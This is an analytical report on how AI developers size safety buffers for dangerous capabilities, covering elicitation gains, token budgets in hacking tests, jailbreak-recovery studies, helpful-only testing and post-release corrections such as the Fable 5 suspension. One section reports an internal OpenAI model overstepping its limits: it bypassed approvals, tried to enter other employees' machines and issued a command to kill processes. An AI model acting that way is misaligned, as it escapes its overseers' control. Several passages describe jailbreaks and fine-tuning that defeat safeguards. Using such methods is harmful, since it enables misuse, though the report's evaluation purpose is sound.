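It is hard to compare enhancements directly, because one may add ten points to a mathematics score and another may halve the errors on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted them to a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the training computation to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need computation C′ to reach the same score, then

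compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers fine-tuned a small model called Toolformer to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a translator. It beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those questions was above 20. The translator did not significantly improve Toolformer's translations, so the gain on translation was about 1.

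Davidson and colleagues sorted enhancements into five types. These are some of their estimates:

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Showing the model a few solved examples | Over 26 on one language test, about 2 on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
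| Prompting | Encouraging the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | About 10 times higher |
| Scaffolding | An agent that explores several possible next steps and reflects on failures | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing among solutions | A second model rates 100 candidate answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
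| Better training data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Better training data | Training a model to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many to more than a twentyfold increase. The low cost of these techniques matters just as much for misuse. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, which only a few companies could afford. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or under $5,000 for a model like GPT-4. Prompting and scaffolding needed no training, so anyone with API access could use them.

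Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that their individual estimates are weak. They ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, which were often meant to promote the enhancement in question. The gain also looks enormous on any test where larger models barely improve, because no realistic amount of extra training would match the enhancement. When they re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller. They trusted the estimates only as a rough picture of what a typical enhancement adds.

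The figures are now mostly of historical interest, partly because developers have built several of these enhancements into their models. OpenAI, for instance, trains its current models to reason at length before they answer. A score from such a model already includes the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, so adding an allowance for it would count it twice. Multiplying the gains together would also be a mistake. Davidson and colleagues suspected that each further enhancement for the same task adds less, but lacked the data to show it.

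A compute-equivalent gain of 5 is also different from an elicitation gap of 5×. The gap in the worked example was a multiple of task length, and using five times as much training compute may lengthen the tasks a model can complete by much more or much less than a factor of five.

### More computation per task

A larger computation budget takes the least skill of all the enhancements open to an API customer. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) combines results from cybersecurity, software, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. AISI ran models with large token budgets and recorded how their success rates changed as the budget grew. A model can use the extra tokens for one long attempt, exploring and correcting its mistakes, or for many shorter attempts, only one of which has to succeed. If the success rate is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower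 bound on what the model can do.

Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two sets of software tasks. Performance on a set of difficult academic questions rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the results differ because extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing whether an attack succeeded.

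AISI's hacking tests show the largest effect of a bigger token budget in a dangerous subject. For the most capable recent models, a 20-fold increase, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the length of task they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. One other recent model went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain. It exceeds the longest task in AISI's hacking suite, which AISI put at 12 hours in May 2026. AISI also reported that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the newest models it tested succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. It had kept the cap to compare models over time, and warned that the capped results understated what they could do. The increase from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence because it stays within the range of task lengths that AISI tested.

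Even the smaller of these effects would overturn the result for the monitored service in the worked example. That example used an elicitation gap of 1.3×, which gave an adjusted score of 8.9 hours, below the 16-hour threshold. If the testers had tested hacking with 2.5 million tokens and customers could buy 50 million, the gap would be at least 6×. A 6× gap would raise the adjusted score to about 41 hours. A gap of 1.3× is reasonable only if the testers have already spent about as much on each task as a serious attacker would.

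Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI looked for the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, and compared it with the time a skilled person would need. When the human time doubled, the minimum number of tokens rose by a factor of between about 1.6 and 2. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones most relevant to a severe attack. For example, no model completed AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. (AISI's published estimates of how long the attack would take a human expert range from 14 to 20 hours.)

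*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier AISI paper, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this simulation and a second one. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the operator. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed in the corporate attack rose from 1.7 of 32 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither simulated network had active defenders, so the results are better evidence of how models use computation than of how they would perform against a well-defended company.

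Spending more on a model's run helps with some kinds of security work more than others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares a set of offensive hacking challenges with a defensive set, in which the model investigates an attack by searching through records. The paper takes completed runs and works out how each would have scored if it had stopped after spending $0.80. Spending more than that raised the success rate on the offensive challenges, because the model had more chances to explore and recover from errors. It brought no meaningful improvement on the defensive challenges, because the model had often missed a key piece of information early on and spent the extra money on searches that could not make up for it.

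In METR's tests of Claude Code, using four times as many tokens made almost no difference. AISI cites METR's results as a reason to doubt that the gains from large budgets extend to all software engineering. Testers therefore cannot assume that a larger budget helps equally in every field. For biological weapons, where a model often cannot check its advice without a laboratory, computation may matter less than the user's expertise, though none of these experiments tested that.

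In practice, evaluators should measure success at increasing budgets until the curve flattens or the cost exceeds what an attacker could pay. AISI has begun to do this and is trying to find the smallest budget that gives an informative result. It also hopes to predict performance at high budgets from runs at lower ones.

The price of computation also affects the growth factor. If the relation in AISI's hacking tests is smooth, each doubling of the token budget lengthens the tasks a model can complete by about 1.6×. Halving the price per token would have the same effect for an attacker with a fixed amount of money. If prices halved within a year, the resulting growth would slightly exceed the 1.5× annual growth in the worked example, even without new techniques.

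### Fine-tuning as a test for unknown prompts

A developer that doesn't let users fine-tune its model may still want its testers to do so, because this can indicate what users might achieve with prompts that nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They applied eight methods for removing biology knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

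They then tried to recover the knowledge with eleven attacks. Five changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model, either by altering its internal signals while it ran or by changing its weights, for instance through fine-tuning. They measured success by the increase in the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test, where guessing would give about 25%.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. As a harder check, AISI contributed its own prompt attack and kept it secret from the team members defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 of the 65 models and did worse on the other five, about 8%. A tester who fine-tunes will therefore usually overestimate what prompt-only users can achieve, as a safety case requires, but may sometimes underestimate it.

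| Model | Score before any attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, with nothing removed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Most successful removal method | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Second most successful removal method | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Method most resistant to tampering | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A tester who only prompted the model in the second row would have concluded that the knowledge was gone, but fine-tuning for no more than 16 steps brought most of it back. The method in the last row resisted tampering much better, but it damaged the model so badly that its writing lost fluency.

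In the first row, where nothing had been removed from the model, the best prompt attack scored slightly higher than the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning appears to give a cautious estimate mainly when the ability is present and something is suppressing it. Refusal training is a form of suppression, and Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they attacked nine versions of the same model, most of which other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. But the first-row result gives less reason to expect that a short fine-tuning run will show how much a clever prompt or a better scaffold could add to an ability that nothing is suppressing.

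The study also used only one small model and mainly tested its knowledge, whereas a hacking test would require long work with tools. The study does not show whether a fine-tuned model with a small token budget would outperform an ordinary model with a very large budget. Based on AISI's evidence, a tester of hacking ability needs to try both.

### Whether testers should have an advantage over users

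The case for giving testers deeper access than users is that testers cannot try every prompt. A successful attempt proves that a model has an ability, but a failed attempt is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because another prompt might have worked. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe.

Users will make far more attempts than any team. Suppose one attempt in 100,000 finds wording that unlocks a dangerous answer. A team that makes 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of finding such wording. Users who together make a million attempts will almost certainly find it, and the person who does can share it with everyone else.

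The testers cannot match a million attempts by users, but they can remove the refusals that those users are trying to get around. With a helpful-only model, they don't need to search for a jailbreak, and fine-tuning can make up for prompts they failed to think of. Barnett and Thiergart had this advantage in mind.

Outside testers often lack this access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. At the lowest, testers can send prompts and read the answers, sometimes from a helpful-only model with the filters off. The middle level adds limited access to the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The highest gives full access, including fine-tuning. Testers who have only the ordinary commercial product may find that its safeguards hide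 the model's real ability and that its usage limits allow too few attempts. They may also be short of time. According to the paper, AISI and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Deeper access creates its own risks. A dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to plan a real attack, or leak what they learned about the filters. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with controlled interfaces, audit records and legal agreements. They also expect better access to reduce false alarms, because testers with more time and information can rerun a test to check whether an alarming result was a mistake.

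The main objection to helpful-only testing is that it measures something the developer does not sell. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an idea of the difference. In a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures that biologists wrote from experience, Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. A tester who did not make that adjustment would have underestimated the model by 15 points, but an ordinary user who cannot get past the refusals gets only the lower level of performance.

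The difference could be much larger for a real attack. OpenAI expects that someone trying to build a biological weapon would need repeated help with their specific problems over many steps, so one successful jailbreak would not be enough. OpenAI therefore relies on refusals, blocks and bans to slow such a person down, and a helpful-only test includes none of these.

How well this friction works depends heavily on how often the attacker can try again. Before Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose, for illustration, that every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success and an attack needed ten separate answers. The attacker would have almost no chance of getting all ten with one attempt at each, but a nearly 90% chance with 50 attempts at each. Real attempts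 are not independent, and bans are meant to stop anyone from making 500 of them, but a refusal rate means little without a limit on retries. OpenAI has a second test that accounts for retries. In it, an attacker adapts its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

The helpful-only test is still worth running, even though the objection is right about what the score means. If a helpful-only model stays below the threshold after the usual adjustments, the developer does not need to show that its safeguards work, because even a perfect jailbreak would not make the model dangerous enough. If the model exceeds the threshold, the developer's case depends on the safeguards, and testers have to attack the product as sold with as much effort as they put into eliciting the capability. Developers should use the helpful-only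 score when deciding which precautions a model requires, and the score with safeguards on when deciding whether those precautions are good enough.

A helpful-only model does not always score higher, either. OpenAI introduced three new biology tests for Astra and published scores for both the ordinary and the helpful-only version on each. The helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting which animal cells certain viruses could enter (0.45 against 0.42) and how a virus would evolve. It did worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein (0.35 against 0.40). The training that removes refusals may weaken some of a model's other abilities, or the differences may be due to chance. OpenAI reported the higher of the two scores for the protein test, which is a sensible rule when estimating an upper bound.

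The objection also assumes that limited access means limited gain. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) weakens this assumption by showing that the outputs of safeguarded models can strengthen open models.

### GPT-6 Astra and its two levels of access

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 with different levels of access to the same model. Its strongest hacking functions went to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), the group included the US government, companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme and others responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. It planned to extend this access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. The general version refuses advanced tasks such as finding ways to exploit software flaws, according to Fast Company Middle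 East. Paying ChatGPT customers and API developers were due to receive Astra within days of the first organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

One score cannot describe both versions. When OpenAI published Astra's results on a set of recent software flaws, it noted that they came from Daybreak Blue access and not the default version. The results are therefore good evidence that the model had crossed the Critical threshold, but not of what an ordinary subscriber could do with it. Judging that requires evidence of how well the refusals and filters hold up.

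The 91.5% refusal rate is part of this evidence, though it could overstate or understate how well the deployed model resists misuse. OpenAI's jailbreak tests leave out the product's additional filters, so the full service should be harder to misuse. But automated attackers wrote the prompts in OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests, and people may find approaches that these attackers missed. OpenAI held one attacker back from training and used it to write half of the prompts, which makes the test more convincing than one that uses only attackers from training.

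For the vetted group, refusals matter much less and the users' skill matters more. OpenAI had its own experts test whether Astra could break into a widely used browser and an operating system. The model could use the web and up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of the task. It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. It also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours.

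The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to give the model any ideas. That design was right for OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what the model can do without human help. But the results probably understate what a vetted professional could do with the model, because in most research of this kind, as OpenAI acknowledges, a person directs the model and steers it away from dead ends. An assessment of vetted access should include a test in which experts guide the model in this way.

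Outside testers reported weaker results. The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The difference from OpenAI's result may come from the choice of targets, the length of the runs or the number of agents. Until the cause is known, a developer should not treat Irregular's result as the limit of what a vetted user could achieve.

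OpenAI gave its outside biology testers access that fits this division. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received a pre-release version of Astra, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards. OpenAI turned its production filters off for the capability tests. SecureBio could therefore examine the model's ability and the protections around it separately.

The general version also varies somewhat between accounts, because OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher-risk. A test on an ordinary account would overstate what the holder of a flagged account could get, if OpenAI has flagged the right people.

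The person using an account with access to the vetted version may not be the person OpenAI approved. OpenAI's own threat model includes stolen accounts, work outside the approved purpose, and harmful projects that a user splits into innocent-looking parts across several accounts. A criminal who takes over a trusted account gets the version with fewer safeguards without passing any checks. The capability score for that version therefore must cover use by criminals as well as approved professionals, at least for as long as a stolen account would keep working.

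## Misuse of a deployed model: how far later correction can replace a buffer

A developer that runs a model on its own service can watch how people use it and restrict or withdraw access if the danger grows. Its safety buffer therefore has to cover only what users might get out of the model before the developer acts, rather than everything they will ever get out of it.

### The argument

The case for a smaller buffer has three premises:

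1. The developer still holds the model, so everyone who uses it depends on a service the developer controls.
2. The developer will notice if users make the model more capable, or if someone misuses it.
3. The developer can respond, and its response will take effect before serious harm occurs.

If all three are true, the buffer has to cover only the gains that users could make before the response takes effect.

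Davidson and colleagues make one version of this argument. They generally favour buffers. A developer can build a buffer into how it scores its tests. In 2023, for example, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and treated a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. But Davidson and colleagues add that developers might need smaller buffers, and less exhaustive enhancement during testing, if they monitor the requests and answers that pass through their service. A developer that saw a dangerous enhancement could then restrict the relevant functions or limit how often people use the model.

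Redwood Research relies instead on the red team repeating its tests. This in effect treats a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which users' methods stay the same.

Redwood's version is easier to defend. In the formula for adjusting a test score, only the growth factor depends on the length of the look-ahead period, so frequent testing reduces that factor but not the elicitation gap or the measurement error, which are both present on the day of release. If a developer does less elicitation and relies on monitoring to compensate, some user will have access to the missed ability before the developer knows it exists. That may be tolerable if causing harm takes months of further work, but not if it takes an afternoon. Davidson and colleagues say only that the need for elicitation "might be lower", and don't estimate by how much.

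A developer can justify releasing a model with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* distinguishes two types, and later correction can support either. An inability safety case is an argument that the model can't do the dangerous thing, and a control safety case is an argument that protections will stop people from using it that way. The developer keeps an inability case up to date by repeating capability tests. Once the model is capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to keep testing and repairing the protections instead.

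### The parts of the look-ahead period

The look-ahead period consists of four delays: waiting for the next test, running it and recognising the result, deciding what to do, and waiting for the decision to take effect. In the worst case, users discover a better method the day after a test, so all four delays count in full.

The table compares two illustrative developers. Both measured a task length of 4 hours against a threshold of 16 hours, with an elicitation gap of 1.3× and a measurement error of 1.5×, as in the earlier example of a monitored service.

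| | Quarterly test, two-week response | Annual test, three-month response |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next test | 3 months | 12 months |
| Detection | 1 week | 1 month |
| Decision | 4 days | 1 month |
| Effect | 3 days | 1 month |
| Look-ahead period | about 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Growth at 1.5× a year | 1.13× | 1.66× |
| Highest measured score that would pass | about 7.3 hours | about 4.9 hours |
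| Growth at 3× a year | 1.38× | 3.9× |
| Highest measured score that would pass | about 6 hours | about 2.1 hours |

Both developers can release the 4-hour model at the slower growth rate, but only the one that tests quarterly can release it at the faster rate. The quarterly schedule is mainly valuable because it protects against a wrong guess about the growth rate, which is very uncertain.

Most of the difference comes from the interval between tests. Suppose methods improve by 3× a year. If the slow developer cut its response time to two weeks but still tested annually, its look-ahead period would fall only to 12.5 months, and growth over that period to 3.1×. If it tested quarterly and kept the three-month response time, growth would fall to 1.7×. Once tests are frequent, a slow response accounts for more of the remaining look-ahead period.

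Even if the developer could respond instantly, it would still need a buffer factor of about 2 in this example to cover the elicitation gap and the measurement error together. What it learns from users may help it estimate the gap better for its next test.

The calculation also assumes that danger grows smoothly, which is a reasonable simplification when scaffolding improves gradually. But protections can fail in a day if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on almost any request. In that case, the growth rate matters less than how long a user with the jailbreak needs to cause harm.

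### Tools for correction

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts the methods companies use to respond to computer break-ins. It lists five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing functions, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. It doesn't rank these by speed, so the times below are rough estimates.

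| Correction | Time to take effect | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banning an account | Minutes, if automatic | One user or group | The user may open or steal another account |
| Limiting requests or computation | Minutes to hours | Everyone, or a chosen class of users | It slows misuse without stopping it |
| Updating a filter | A day to several weeks | Anyone who sends similar requests | It also blocks some harmless work |
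| Removing fine-tuning, tools or long inputs | Hours to days | Everyone who uses the function | It may break customers' software |
| Restricting access to approved customers | Hours, if the list exists | Everyone else | An attacker may take over an approved account |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours | All users | It interrupts every legitimate use |

A broad correction can be faster to carry out than a narrow one. Turning a model off is technically simple, while training a filter to block one kind of request without blocking similar harmless ones can take weeks. The slow part of a withdrawal is usually the decision, because everyone who relies on the model loses it at once.

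Limits on computation can reduce the capability a user has as well as how often he uses it. In AISI's hacking tests, models could complete much longer tasks when they had larger token budgets, so a strict limit could remove much of a user's advantage, provided that he cannot spread the work across several accounts. O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company raises its hourly request limit after a long period of safe use. Autonomous agents that users had been experimenting with begin to work, and someone soon uses them in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers with safety-critical uses, and keeps it for several months while it identifies the attackers.

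O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which fixes its cause. If a user has been designing a dangerous pathogen with the model, closing the account may contain the incident, but not if the user has already circulated the design. The developer can then restrict the model to approved customers to prevent a second case while working on a lasting fix. That fix may require retraining and a good deal of testing to make sure it works and hasn't caused a new problem.

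Much of the time a developer can save in responding to misuse is time spent deciding what to do. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers set triggers in advance, write down who may act on them, and train staff in the procedure. In another of their scenarios, a model starts misbehaving at one in the morning and the security team on duty shuts it down before dawn, because the plan lets the team act without first contacting the chief executive. They also advise developers to include in customer contracts the right to restrict a model, with exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) likewise treats preset thresholds and continuous logging as conditions for correction to work. A developer that has the technical means to withdraw a model but no agreed trigger may spend most of its look-ahead period deciding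 whether to act.

### Modelling the response

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show if it relied on correction. The paper's hypothetical model is dangerous without its safeguards, so the developer can't make an inability case. The safety case covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

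The developer starts by measuring how much work its safeguards add. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get useful answers to them. For each red team member, the developer records the number of requests fulfilled as a function of the hours spent getting past the safeguards. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, because actually banning their accounts would interrupt the search for jailbreaks. It estimates the penalty by having a separate team try to get around bans and identity checks.

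The next step converts this delay into a change in the novice's chance of success:

p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

Here r is the number of requests a novice has made, Q is how many he would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time he needs to get r requests past them. The two p's are his chances of success with and without safeguards, as functions of the time he has spent. Suppose he needs answers to 100 requests and would make five a day, which takes 20 days without safeguards. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, he reaches the same chance of success only after 80 days, and many people will have given up by then. To estimate the annual risk, the developer averages the chance of success over how long novices are willing to persist, then multiplies this by the number of attempts per year and the expected damage from a successful one.

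Clymer and colleagues then add three policies for how the developer responds to risk. First, the developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. Second, it keeps the red team working after release, with months to search for jailbreaks and money to buy them on the black market, as a novice might. Third, if the estimate shows that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. It therefore has to compare the threshold with the risk forecast a month ahead as well as today's risk.

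To check whether acting within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated novices who begin their attempts at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the model helps them as much as it would without any safeguards. The risk takes time to rise because each novice still has work to do. On average across many simulations, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer that acted within one month would have two months to spare.

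The structure of this argument is more useful than its three-month figure. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary and describe the whole analysis as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack, which seems optimistic because a well-publicised jailbreak might attract new attackers. The simulation covers only novices, and an expert group that needs the model for just one difficult step could finish much sooner.

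Still, the simulation gives developers a practical rule, which is to estimate how long the most dangerous plausible user would need to cause harm after every safeguard had failed, and make sure they can respond in less time. They can also practise the response before release, as Clymer and colleagues suggest, and use the measured time instead of assuming a month.

### Noticing new abilities and misuse

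Using a model can reveal problems that tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to work on open-ended problems for long periods and made available to some of its staff. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI credited this work with disproving a well-known mathematical conjecture, the Erdős unit distance conjecture. But the model's persistence also gave it more opportunities to do things its users didn't want, and OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

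In the low-severity incidents that OpenAI lists, the model opened a second coding session with a setting that skips approvals, although it didn't need that setting. When it found that a resource had disappeared, it explored other machines and tried unsuccessfully to enter some belonging to other employees. It also issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

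OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step may look acceptable even when the sequence leads to harm. It found that improvement on the new tests correlated with safer behaviour in real use, and then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that a developer can find a gap in its tests, pause use of the model and fix the gap. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because the users were employees with no reason to hide their actions, and the problem was the model's own conduct. The pause was also less disruptive than withdrawing a public product, since no outside customers depended on the model.

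Outside customers who misuse a model are harder to spot. Hacking is the clearest example because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A request to find flaws in a piece of software may come from the company that wrote it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can also space out suspicious requests so that nobody connects them. If the developer makes its monitoring more sensitive, staff get more false alarms and may start to ignore them.

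Monitoring also requires records. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customer data to be kept for 30 days so that it could study and fix jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy had "real costs" with customers. Some businesses don't want a supplier to keep their data. A developer that agrees to delete it at once can still run an automatic filter on each request, but it can't check later who else used a newly discovered jailbreak. Even with 30 days of records, it would lose the beginning of an attack that someone prepared over three months.

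Repeated capability tests avoid these problems because they don't depend on catching a user in the act. If the red team finds that a new scaffold makes the model much better at hacking, the developer can respond even if it sees nothing suspicious in its logs. For misuse that resembles ordinary work, developers should therefore base the length of the look-ahead period on their testing schedule and treat user monitoring as an additional protection.

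### Acting before the harm

Correction works best when the attacker needs the model repeatedly, as a novice trying to make a pathogen probably would. Each question gives the developer another chance to notice the misuse and cut off access, and even a late ban can make the project fail.

If one answer is enough to cause harm, banning the user afterwards comes too late to prevent it. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of text that explains how to design a new pathogen, where the possible damage is done once the user receives it. They recommend an automatic filter that blocks such answers before the user sees them. Clymer and colleagues also say that their type of safety case is hard to justify if a few requests can cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. For these threats, a developer can't rely on later correction in place of a buffer. It needs either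 a model that is safely below the threshold or safeguards that stop the first attempt at misuse.

Automated systems can also cause damage faster than people can react. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. An attacker running hundreds of copies of a model could similarly do a great deal of harm before a human reviewer opens the case. Automatic limits can reduce the delay to minutes, but they will sometimes interrupt legitimate customers.

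Customers' dependence on a model also slows correction. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues note that few other products depended on either by then. A model built into the systems of hospitals, emergency services or power companies is much harder to turn off, because the interruption can itself cause serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest arranging substitutes in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and letting critical customers keep their access when others lose it. Letting those customers keep access weakens the correction, because it leaves some accounts worth stealing.

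The developer also has financial reasons to hesitate, because withdrawing a model costs revenue and may send customers to a less careful competitor. A long period without corrections could therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the developer has set its triggers too high. An outside reviewer checking whether a developer would really respond in two weeks should ask for a rehearsal or a past case.

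### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The largest such case so far involved two versions of one underlying model, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and produced code showing how to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of their report, Anthropic received an order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals from using either model.

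Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users could return to Fable 5 on 1 July. The interruption therefore lasted 18 to 19 days. McCann's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) gives 19 days, while the headline of Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) rounds it down to two weeks.

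The suspension shows that a company can almost immediately withdraw a model with hundreds of millions of users. It also shows how easily a targeted restriction can become a general one. The government had ordered Anthropic to exclude a particular group, but Anthropic didn't have the identity checks needed to exclude only that group. A developer that plans to restrict some users while serving others has to build those checks in advance.

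The repair took longer than the withdrawal. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is the kind of substitute O'Brien and colleagues recommend.

It is less clear whether the suspension prevented any harm. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read software and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it compared, which makes the claim easier to check. It also reported that government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards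 and found both extremely strong.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow jailbreak was not a good enough reason to recall a widely used product. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases of leading models. Anthropic has a point, since every current safeguard has some narrow weakness. But a developer that justifies a small buffer by its power to withdraw the model must be willing to withdraw it before the evidence is complete. Outside researchers found the problem and a government ordered the suspension, so we can infer little from the suspension about when Anthropic would have acted on its own.

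A common scale for jailbreaks would make such decisions faster. Anthropic has proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that someone is already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, and waiting until then to act would be far too late. The rating for attacker effort could support an earlier trigger, because it indicates how much time the developer has left.

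Anthropic also uses the term "safety margin" for how far its filters reach beyond dangerous requests, rather than for a gap in a test score. It sets the filters to block requests that are probably harmless, so that a small jailbreak exposes only harmless requests and leaves the dangerous ones blocked. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wide margin can give the developer more time to respond, because attackers may have to get through several layers of less dangerous requests first, and their attempts may show up in the logs.

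### Open models limit what withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawing a model helps only while attackers can't get the same ability elsewhere. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general capabilities index. The gap averaged 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the lag at three months.

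The lag appears to be longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months on a separate index of cyber capabilities. The general estimate may also be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, possibly because developers tune their models to tests they can see. It also notes that some services run open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag, though it may differ for any particular dangerous ability.

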